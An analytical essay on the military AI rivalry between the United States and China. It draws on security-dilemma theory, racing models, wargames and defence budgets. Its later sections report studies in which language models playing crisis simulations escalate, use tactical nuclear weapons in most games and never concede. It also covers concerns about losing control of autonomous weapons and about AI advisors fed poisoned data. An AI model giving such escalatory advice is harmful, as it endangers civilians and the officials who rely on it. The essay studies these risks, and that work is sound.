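# The military AI arms race and the security dilemma between states

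## The security dilemma and how it applies to military AI

Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from planning supplies and sorting intelligence to choosing and attacking targets. The United States and China lead its development, and both governments treat it as central to their future military power. Many researchers worry more about this rivalry than about any single weapon. Their worry rests on the security dilemma, an older idea from international relations that the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so those states respond.

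1. A state builds military AI for its own defence.
2. A rival reads the new systems as a threat.
3. The rival builds systems to match.
4. Each side, afraid that the other will field its systems first or fight faster, shortens testing or gives machines more control.

Both states then end up less safe than if neither had begun, though neither wanted that. The process can stop at any step. A rival may not react, or may respond with something other than AI, and an army that matches its rival may still test everything it buys. Whether armies skip testing matters most, because matching a rival often does little more than cost money.

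### An old problem between states

The political scientist John Herz named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that states must protect themselves because no authority stands above them. When some gather power to escape the power of others, the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and the cycle continues. In his account, this cycle can arise without an aggressor.

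*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines what makes the security dilemma more or less severe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states can rarely protect themselves without alarming others. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy able to do that could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half right. The German fleet was indeed an instrument against Britain, but the British overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to Britain's own fleet.

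Jervis also used Rousseau's Stag Hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but a hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit eats a little and ruins the hunt for the rest. Everybody's first choice is to cooperate, yet cooperation fails if each doubts the others. A British army memorandum of 1903 shows this doubt in practice. It compared building a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border with leaving the ground to Russia. If Britain built alone, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia built alone, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, the railways would cancel each other out at great expense, but that was still better than being the only side without one, so the memorandum favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

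In Jervis's account, the strongest driver of the dilemma is how much a state would lose by showing restraint when its rival does not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters expected near-certain catastrophe if the Soviets got there first. The debate on AI now involves the same disagreement. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that an intense security dilemma could arise solely from the belief that the first state to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly all intellectual work) could dominate the world. The belief could have this effect even if it were false, so Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General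 Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, advises whichever state is ahead to avoid overselling what its AI could do in war.

### Why software is a hard case

In Jervis's theory, which Glaser (1997) restates in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking or defending is easier and cheaper with the weapons available. Where defence is cheaper, a state can protect itself without acquiring the means to conquer its neighbours. The second is whether other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, cannot advance into a neighbour's territory, so seeing a state build one gives its neighbours some reassurance.

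These conditions combine to give four possible worlds. The most dangerous is the one where attack is easier than defence and states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If defence has the advantage but the weapons still look alike, the dilemma persists in a milder form. If states can tell the weapons apart, one that wants only safety can show this by buying defensive weapons, and if defence also has the advantage, states have little to fear.

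Software makes weapons hard to tell apart because its capability is invisible from outside. Grey could count German battleships, but AI systems are not easy to count, as Scharre (2021) notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. An update can change what a drone can do without changing anything a satellite could photograph. Rendall and colleagues add that even direct assessments of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could study the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

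The other reason is that the same system serves both defense and attack. A program that sorts satellite images can warn of an invasion or pick targets for one. Qi (2026) describes a more serious case in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*. AI that improves reconnaissance and strike capabilities could help the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then feel that it must use those forces or lose them, whatever the reconnaissance was for.

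The overlap extends to civilian technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are almost indistinguishable and both sectors depend on it. A government could try to reassure its rival by opening its systems to inspection. But an inspector who saw enough to be reassured would also see algorithms, training data and patterns of deployment, which could help the rival find weaknesses to attack.

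The balance between offence and defence is less clear. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) say in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that nobody knows whether AI will help cyberattack or cyberdefence more. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon replies that decoys, concealment and other countermeasures would thwart such efforts. The evidence does not yet show whether military AI belongs in Jervis's most dangerous world, where offence has the advantage, or in his second, less dangerous one, where defence does.

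Even if states could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, they would still have some doubt about each other's motives. As Glaser acknowledges, states that want only security sometimes buy offensive weapons too. They may want them to keep a promise to defend allies, to retake territory lost at the start of a war, or to deter an attack by threatening to strike back. The first reason fits the United States closely, since its allies in Asia are near China and far from the US mainland.

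Computer espionage is a precedent for the security dilemma in military AI. Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* describes how states break into foreign networks partly to defend themselves, because the best warning of a rival's attack may come from inside the rival's own systems. A rival that finds the intruder cannot tell whether the aim is spying or sabotage, since both begin with the same access. Waiting to find out is risky, because a serious attack takes long preparation and the intruder may already be preparing one. AI could make this worse. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to help attackers hide their identity, which might lead a victim to retaliate against the wrong country. Still, governments have found foreign intruders in their networks for many years without going to war over them, so the precedent is better evidence that rivals misread defensive acts than that the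 misreading ends in disaster.

### From matching to cutting corners

Making a rival insecure is not obviously bad, since an insecure rival may be deterred. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes the question of why it is harmful from Glaser and answers it for AI. Scharre thinks military AI spending is far too small to count as an arms race, but he regards the security dilemma as real and thinks the harm lies in how rivals' reactions change war itself. For example, Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on it, and soldiers on both sides suffered while neither side gained much.

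With AI, the change might come through speed. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors handed decisions to "Terminators" that decided faster than people, even if they decided badly. A force that keeps a person in each decision may make better decisions and still lose to a force that does not wait for one. If both sides stop waiting, commanders lose the ability to slow or stop a war. In the extreme case, called a flash war, opposing systems escalate before anyone can intervene.

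A military that fears being second may also field an AI system before it knows how the system fails. Machine-learning systems fail in unfamiliar ways, and armed forces lack settled methods for testing them. Scharre's example of haste is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a particular aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor, so the case shows that militaries skip tests when hurried but gives little evidence of how much rivals hurry them. Scharre also sees incentives against haste, because commanders want weapons that work and forces that obey.

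Hendrycks and colleagues extend the argument. They sort catastrophic risks from AI into four groups, including one they call the "AI race", and make three claims about its military side.

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once activated, let a government attack without risking its own soldiers. Public support for wars tends to fall as casualties mount, so leaders who expect no deaths among their own troops lose a strong reason to avoid war. Remote-controlled weapons already keep their operators out of danger, but each needs a human operator and a communications link that an enemy can jam, which limits how many a state can use. Autonomous weapons can attack without either, so a state can use more of them.

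One argument is that military AI creates a need for more AI. It helps commanders cope with the flood of information from a modern battlefield, which speeds up the fighting. People then have less time to decide, so they need more AI. On this view, humans eventually can't assess the situation at all and must leave the decisions to machines.

The last claim is that leaders may knowingly accept a risk of extinction. In the paper's example, leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of weaponised superhuman AI if they make their weapons more autonomous, and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they don't. People who see the war as a struggle for existence might choose the 10 percent risk. These figures are illustrative and not based on data.

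The example still shows what such a choice depends on. Let *D* be the harm of defeat and *E* the harm of extinction, and suppose that automating removes the risk of defeat entirely. A leader who weighs expected harms will automate when 0.10 × *E* is less than 0.99 × *D*, or when extinction is less than about ten times as bad as defeat. Few people would, on reflection, rate extinction so low, but a leader who expects defeat to destroy the nation may see little difference between the two outcomes. The choice also looks worse when both states are considered together. If two rivals each run an independent 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one loses control is 19 percent, and neither has gained the certain victory that justified the risk.

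### How Washington and Beijing describe each other

Official American documents have long presented Chinese and Russian carelessness as the danger. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI, judged in its 2021 report that both countries would probably field AI systems after less rigorous testing than the United States. In the passage that Scharre quotes, the commission went on to recommend that the United States warn others how unsafe systems could accidentally escalate a conflict. The commissioners therefore understood this risk, but they expected it to come mainly from China and Russia.

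Later American statements put more stress on winning. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another body that advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. In January 2025 President Trump issued an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the action plan that followed was titled *Winning the Race*. These documents cover the whole economy, not only weapons, but a planner in Beijing will find few signs of defensive intent in them.

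The key Chinese term is "intelligentized warfare", meaning war in which AI is central to command, weapons and decisions. According to Qi, who teaches at Peking University, Xi Jinping has repeatedly urged the armed forces to speed up their "intelligentization"; the wider goal is a world-class military by the middle of the century. Chinese military thinkers have discussed a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. In connection with this idea, Scharre cites a 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the army's command college in Nanjing. American writers call much the same prospect "hyperwar". Strategists in both countries thus foresaw the loss of human control that the argument warns about, and attributed it to the speed of combat.

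Chinese officials describe American policy as a bid for supremacy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes a July 2023 speech to the UN Security Council by Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador. Zhang accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing the development of others, and urged states to oppose the use of AI for military hegemony. In 2018, Xi had told the Politburo to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. Abiri cautions that because Beijing's internal deliberations are closed, scholars must infer its intentions from public messages that are partly performance.

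Qi's account of the result closely fits the second and third steps. Each side sees the other's new deployments as pressure and spends as much or more to catch up. Both governments have said they do not want an arms race, but Qi writes that neither is willing to look weak.

### Whether either power wants only safety

Qi, however, thinks this situation is worse than a classic security dilemma, in which both states would be content with things as they are and only fear drives them apart. In Qi's view, China and the United States each hope to use AI to change the balance in their own favour. The political scientist Randall Schweller argued more generally in 1996 that if one state is greedy, meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than safety, its neighbours are right to be afraid and there is no security dilemma.

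Glaser disagrees because a greedy state can also want security, so its rival's weapons can still frighten it into building more than it would from greed alone. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, goes much further, arguing that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. But Rosato means his theory to replace the one based on offence and defence, and if great powers compete almost regardless of their weapons, the opacity of software explains less about why they compete than it seemed to.

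The objection weakens the case for reassurance more than it weakens the explanation of why states rush the testing of military AI. Two ambitious powers that fear defeat have the same reason to rush as two that want only safety. But states that want only safety are in a Stag Hunt, where each side most prefers mutual restraint, so reassurance may be enough to bring it about. States that would rather arm while the other holds back are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and reassurance will not persuade them to show restraint. Jervis thought that even these states could cooperate if they expected to face each other indefinitely, but each would need some confidence that the other could not cheat, which is hard to get with software.

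### Race talk at home

Another objection is that much talk of an AI race has little to do with foreign armies. Abiri gives examples of people using it to oppose domestic regulation. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing, he said America should beat China through innovation and not burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and in the same submission argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Abiri finds a looser parallel in China, where regulators dropped a proposed licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI but kept strict controls on content.

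Talk of a race also helps to win budgets. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then a US under secretary of defense, called for more investment, saying that there might be an AI arms race but that America was not yet in it. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier exaggerations of foreign threats by groups with inside knowledge and something to gain. They see little public sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States constructed and promoted almost all of the story that it is.

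This is a serious objection to taking American descriptions of China at face value, but it applies to only part of the argument. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes about superintelligence, and a country may stay out of a race to build it while working hard on drones and targeting software, as Qi says China is doing. The regulations in Abiri's examples bind commercial developers and don't directly affect how an army tests a weapon, although an army that buys commercial models will be relying on products that missed any checks their makers skipped.

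Talk of an arms race can do harm even when the speaker's motive is selfish. A foreign ministry cannot easily tell whether a senator's threat is meant for Beijing or meant to win a committee vote. Rendall and colleagues think that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the arms race story becomes widely accepted.

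## What formal models and simulated crises show

No two rival powers have yet fought a war in which AI made the main decisions, so researchers have studied the danger through mathematics and games. The best-known mathematical treatment, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), models how much safety competing teams give up to be the first to build very powerful AI. The teams could be companies or states.

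### How a lead buys safety

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

How much safety the teams give up depends partly on enmity, *e*, which is how much a team minds a rival winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so it doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0 and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

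Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to gamble. If Δ/*e* is more than 1, the leader can choose complete safety.

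With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader can maintain safety of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5 with the same lead, the leader can maintain safety of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40 percent. The leader can be more careful because a less hostile follower has less reason to take risks. If the teams are level, the formula gives a safety of zero.

The paper also varies the number of teams and what they know. The table gives the risk of disaster calculated from the paper's formulas, assuming full enmity and capabilities that range from 0 to 2. With that range, the largest possible gap in capability between two teams is twice what a team gains by dropping every precaution.

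| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but not when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

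More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a leader that can see a rival close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead. This is a problem for proposals to calm a rivalry through openness. But the information in the model is about capability, and a government that could check its rival's safety testing might have less reason to cut its own.

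The model fits a race to superintelligence better than the purchase of drones. It has one round and one winner, and only the winner's safety precautions matter. Armies buy many systems over decades, and coming second with one of them is rarely disastrous. The model also assumes that precautions always slow development, but skipping tests can lose time too, because a weapon that fails in the field may have to go back to its developers. *Racing to the Precipice* therefore shows that sensible rivals could race into disaster under certain conditions, but not how often real rivals face those conditions.

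### When it pays to hold back

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, change some of these conditions and find that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each of two states chooses either to race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause for maximum safety. Neither can reduce safety gradually. The stronger state is more likely to win, but not certain to. Most importantly, a catastrophe can be far worse than losing, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* a team with full enmity considers the two equally bad.

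The effect is clearest when two equal states compete and the winner takes everything. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. At the lower of the two levels of uncertainty the paper illustrates, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

If *C* is 1, racing against a pausing rival is worth 0.57 and pausing is worth 0.50, so the state races. If *C* is 3, racing is worth only 0.33, so a state that expects its rival to pause will pause too. But if it expects its rival to race, it loses less by racing than by pausing. Mutual racing and mutual pausing are then both stable, as in Jervis's Stag Hunt, and which one results depends on trust. By the paper's formulas, this is true when *C* is between about 1.6 and about 8.9. Below that range both states race, and above it each pauses whatever the other does.

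Greater uncertainty about the contest makes restraint easier, because cutting safety then gives a less reliable advantage. If the uncertainty doubles, the limits of the zone fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller prize for the winner also lowers them. When states are unequal, the leader can pause while the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The model's "moratorium" is more a careful race than a ban, because two equal states that both pause still have a 50 percent chance each of building superintelligence first. The result also depends on how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing open letters from experts, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence of public worry but weaker evidence of what a president would risk in a confrontation, and Washington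 has since put more emphasis on winning the race. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

The hopeful result is also hard to extend to ordinary weapons. A faulty drone does not endanger both governments, so the model's main reason for restraint is missing. But there is also less reason to race, because having a slightly better drone does not give one side total victory.

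### Flash war

Both models treat danger as something that states choose, so they don't cover flash war, which nobody chooses. Flash war is usually compared to the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon an automated program began selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion without regard to price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, and prices collapsed. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes. A five-second halt in futures trading on the Chicago exchange broke the cycle, and prices recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, and regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading when prices move too far.

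No one can pause a war the way an exchange can pause trading, no regulator has authority over states, and a missile strike can't be cancelled like a trade. Some military systems already have to act faster than people can. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, cites cyberdefence and missile defences such as the Aegis system on warships, where waiting for a person could mean losing the ship. It considers defensive systems less worrying than offensive ones, although a missile defence that misidentifies its target could shoot down an airliner.

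A flash war might not need autonomous weapons. In a fictional history from NDU Press (2018), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange after less than two hours of crisis. Neither side has fielded fully autonomous weapons, and each believes it is acting in self-defence. Because the story is fiction, it can serve as a warning but not as evidence. The comparison with the Flash Crash is also only partly apt, because trading programs had authority to buy and sell, while most serious military actions still need a person's approval. The danger grows as governments remove that requirement or leave the person giving approval too little time to think.

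### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that it could hit back after an attack. Even if Fearon is right that countermeasures would keep missiles and submarines hidden from AI, a government could still lose that confidence. RAND, an American research organisation, argued in a 2018 paper on AI and nuclear risk that the perceived potential of AI matters to deterrence whether or not the capability exists. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire.

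Early warning is another weak point. Software that combines data from many sensors might spot an attack sooner and give leaders more time, but it could also be wrong. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), experts convened by RAND worried that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received false information. An enemy might supply that information by hacking the system, corrupting its training data or manipulating its inputs.

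Faster fighting could also shorten the time for nuclear decisions and tempt governments to automate launches. Most nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep people in control, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all would do so. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. They think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are falling behind.

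A government might even give up control on purpose. In a survey experiment summarised in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. The respondents were not in a real crisis, so the result shows how people perceive such threats rather than what a leader would do. Still, it suggests a motive for automation other than speed.

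### A wargame with machines on both sides

RAND tested some of these worries in a wargame that it reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In its future scenario, China dominates East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all of them have AI and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the moves:

1. The United States and Japan held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
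2. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
3. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, which sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.
4. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
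5. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which withdrew, and declared victory. The American side said that it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

Yuna Wong, who led the study, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. The first deaths ended that possibility, and afterwards "it was a different game".

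RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but misunderstanding seems at least as important as speed in the sequence above. The Americans could not interpret a move an AI had suggested, and China may have thought attacking uncrewed craft was low-risk.

The game also suggested that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger. The United States and Japan mostly fought that way, while China relied on AI for decisions and exposed more people to danger. But the safer arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting to China. If real commanders expected the same result, they would have a reason to give machines more control, even though they knew this could make escalation more likely.

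This was one game, and other players might have acted differently. Human players also cannot move at machine speed, so a wargame can represent that speed only through rules its designers write. The game is good evidence that sensible people can misread a rival's machines, but it doesn't show how likely that is in a real crisis.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models can cheaply play thousands of simulated crises, and researchers now use them as players. Payne told Axios (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but said that models already advise human strategists. These experiments are therefore mainly relevant to the advice officials may receive.

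*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the design of an early and influential 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. Eight copies of a model each ran a fictional country through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a conflict. The researchers tested five models, all now out of date, in a neutral scenario, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five tended to build up arms, and none reduced tensions over the course of a simulation. The most aggressive was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained with human feedback, a method in which people score a model's answers and developers reward the preferred ones.

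Later work shows how much depends on the choice of model. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model to rate its willingness to order a military intervention from 0 to 100. He used 640 versions of five scenarios and ran each 100 times. The average rating was about 35, while OpenAI's larger GPT-4o averaged only 2.1. For GPT-4o-mini, high support at home raised the rating by about 26 points and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23, while the costs of war had much less effect.

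In a recent simulation by Payne, a professor at King's College London, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action had changed knew it was an accident.

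At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Threats of strategic nuclear attack, meaning attack on the enemy's homeland, occurred in 76 percent. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because an accident had raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. King's College London (2026) presented the 95 percent figure as the share of games with nuclear threats, but the paper gives it for the use of tactical weapons and also for games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

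In Payne's scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic attack within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, so the situation alone did not produce the escalation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadlines came with different stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

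The set-up encouraged aggression. Every game had a winner, a leader was told in some prompts that the opportunity might not come again, and the model faced no consequences for losing. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. Real leaders have stepped back from nuclear crises, whereas the models conceded nothing, which is a reason to doubt that they behave like those leaders. In an earlier US–China wargame that Payne cites, models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts.

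Models' answers were much less escalatory in a larger study. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. They chose to use them in less than 2 percent.

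Part of the gap arises because Payne counted nuclear use per game, and an average game had about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games that long would include at least one use. The rest probably comes from Payne's format, in which a crisis could build over many turns and one side had to win. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single choice and always offered the option of not escalating.

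Their study also found that models answered inconsistently. When they asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, the model chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 percent when advising the United States. The study doesn't establish whether this gap reflects bias or real differences in policy. It also has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether a model would make a government more aggressive than its own officials would.

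Even the language of the question can affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine rounds of a worsening crisis, in which only their side had nuclear weapons, and asked for a decision in the tenth. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Two allied governments could therefore get opposite advice from the same model about the same crisis if each consulted it in its own language.

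## What spending, testing and battlefield use show

Budgets, testing rules and recent wars are evidence of what rivals have done so far, whereas models and wargames suggest what they might do under pressure. The sceptics have a strong case on budgets.

### Whether it is an arms race

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more states. The states had to be roughly comparable in strength, and the growth had to result from military pressure between them rather than domestic politics. Military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, by Wallace's measure, they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent.

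In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre applied this test to AI and found that it was not met. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion for AI research in the 2020 US defence budget, roughly 0.7 percent of the total. Scharre also drew on Heather Roff, who wrote in 2019 that talk of an arms race misrepresents how countries compete. AI is less like a missile than like electricity or the combustion engine, which changed armies along with everything else. Private companies account for most AI spending, and little of their spending goes to weapons.

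However, Wallace's test covers whole defence budgets, and software is cheap. Doubling the Pentagon's AI research in 2020 would have raised its total spending by less than 1 percent. Low spending is a good reason to avoid the term "arms race" but weak evidence that states are not rushing to develop military AI.

For the 2027 budget, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that develops drones and the software to coordinate them. The group had received $225.9 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, so the request was about 240 times that amount.

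Much of that jump comes from a change in how the spending is counted. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together all the department's unmanned programmes, including training and upkeep. A fairer baseline is the $13.4 billion the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems in 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. The new request is about four times as large. The group would also have up to five years to spend the money, which averages less than $11 billion a year over the full period, although officials plan to spend more in the early years.

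Only a small part of the money is for autonomy itself. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) lists $16.9 billion for unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against enemy ones, and $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack. "Collaborative autonomy", which lets machines work together, would get $4.5 billion, about 8 percent of the total.

By early December 2026 Congress had approved none of it. All but $1 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said in November that Congress was out of time for such a bill and that total defence spending would probably end up closer to $1 trillion, as Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons*. Congress had not passed a full-year defence budget either, and stopgap funding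 was due to run out on 11 December, according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*.

The best guide to what Congress might accept is the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Defense, 2027*, which adds $3 billion for the group to the regular budget. That is a small fraction of the request, but about thirteen times what the group received in 2026. The committee objected more to the method of funding than to drones. It complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that almost a year after the previous reconciliation law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money.

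US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to begin work by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the project's leaders as writing that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress passed no law.

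China publishes no budget for military AI. Its official defence budget grew by 7.2 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, and many foreign analysts think this budget leaves out a good deal of military spending. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a Georgetown University study, examined 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2020 and estimated that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That suggests spending in the low billions at the time, as in the United States, but an estimate this old is weak evidence of spending in 2026.

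Wallace's test is less conclusive now than when Scharre applied it. Pentagon officials described their general budget request as a 22.6 percent increase, which would be well above the 10 percent threshold. If that percentage refers to the $1.15 trillion base budget, the previous base was about $940 billion, and Coons's $1 trillion would mean growth of 6 to 7 percent before inflation. That growth would be below the threshold, as is China's 7.2 percent.

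The growth also has causes other than China. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney cited the war in Ukraine when he explained the drone request to reporters. Congress also wants to replace munitions that American forces have used up. Linda Bilmes, a budget specialist at Harvard, said the total request of $1.5 trillion, including reconciliation, had no basis in military need. The sceptics are therefore still right that overall spending does not amount to an arms race. Drones could become an exception if Congress paid for a fourfold increase, but without a Chinese figure nobody could say whether China was racing too.

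### Whether being first matters

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions how much a country gains by winning the race. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries gain lasting power from a general-purpose technology more by spreading it through the economy than by inventing it or dominating a new industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically because it spread machine tools and mass production across many industries. That spread took decades and depended on many ordinary engineers.

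In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) similarly argue that how widely a military uses a capability matters more than whether it fields the most advanced version first. If so, competition over most military AI is unlike the winner-takes-all contest in *Racing to the Precipice*, and a state that spends an extra six months on testing loses little. But Ding's evidence concerns decades, and a commander who expects a war over Taiwan within a few years may still care a great deal about those six months.

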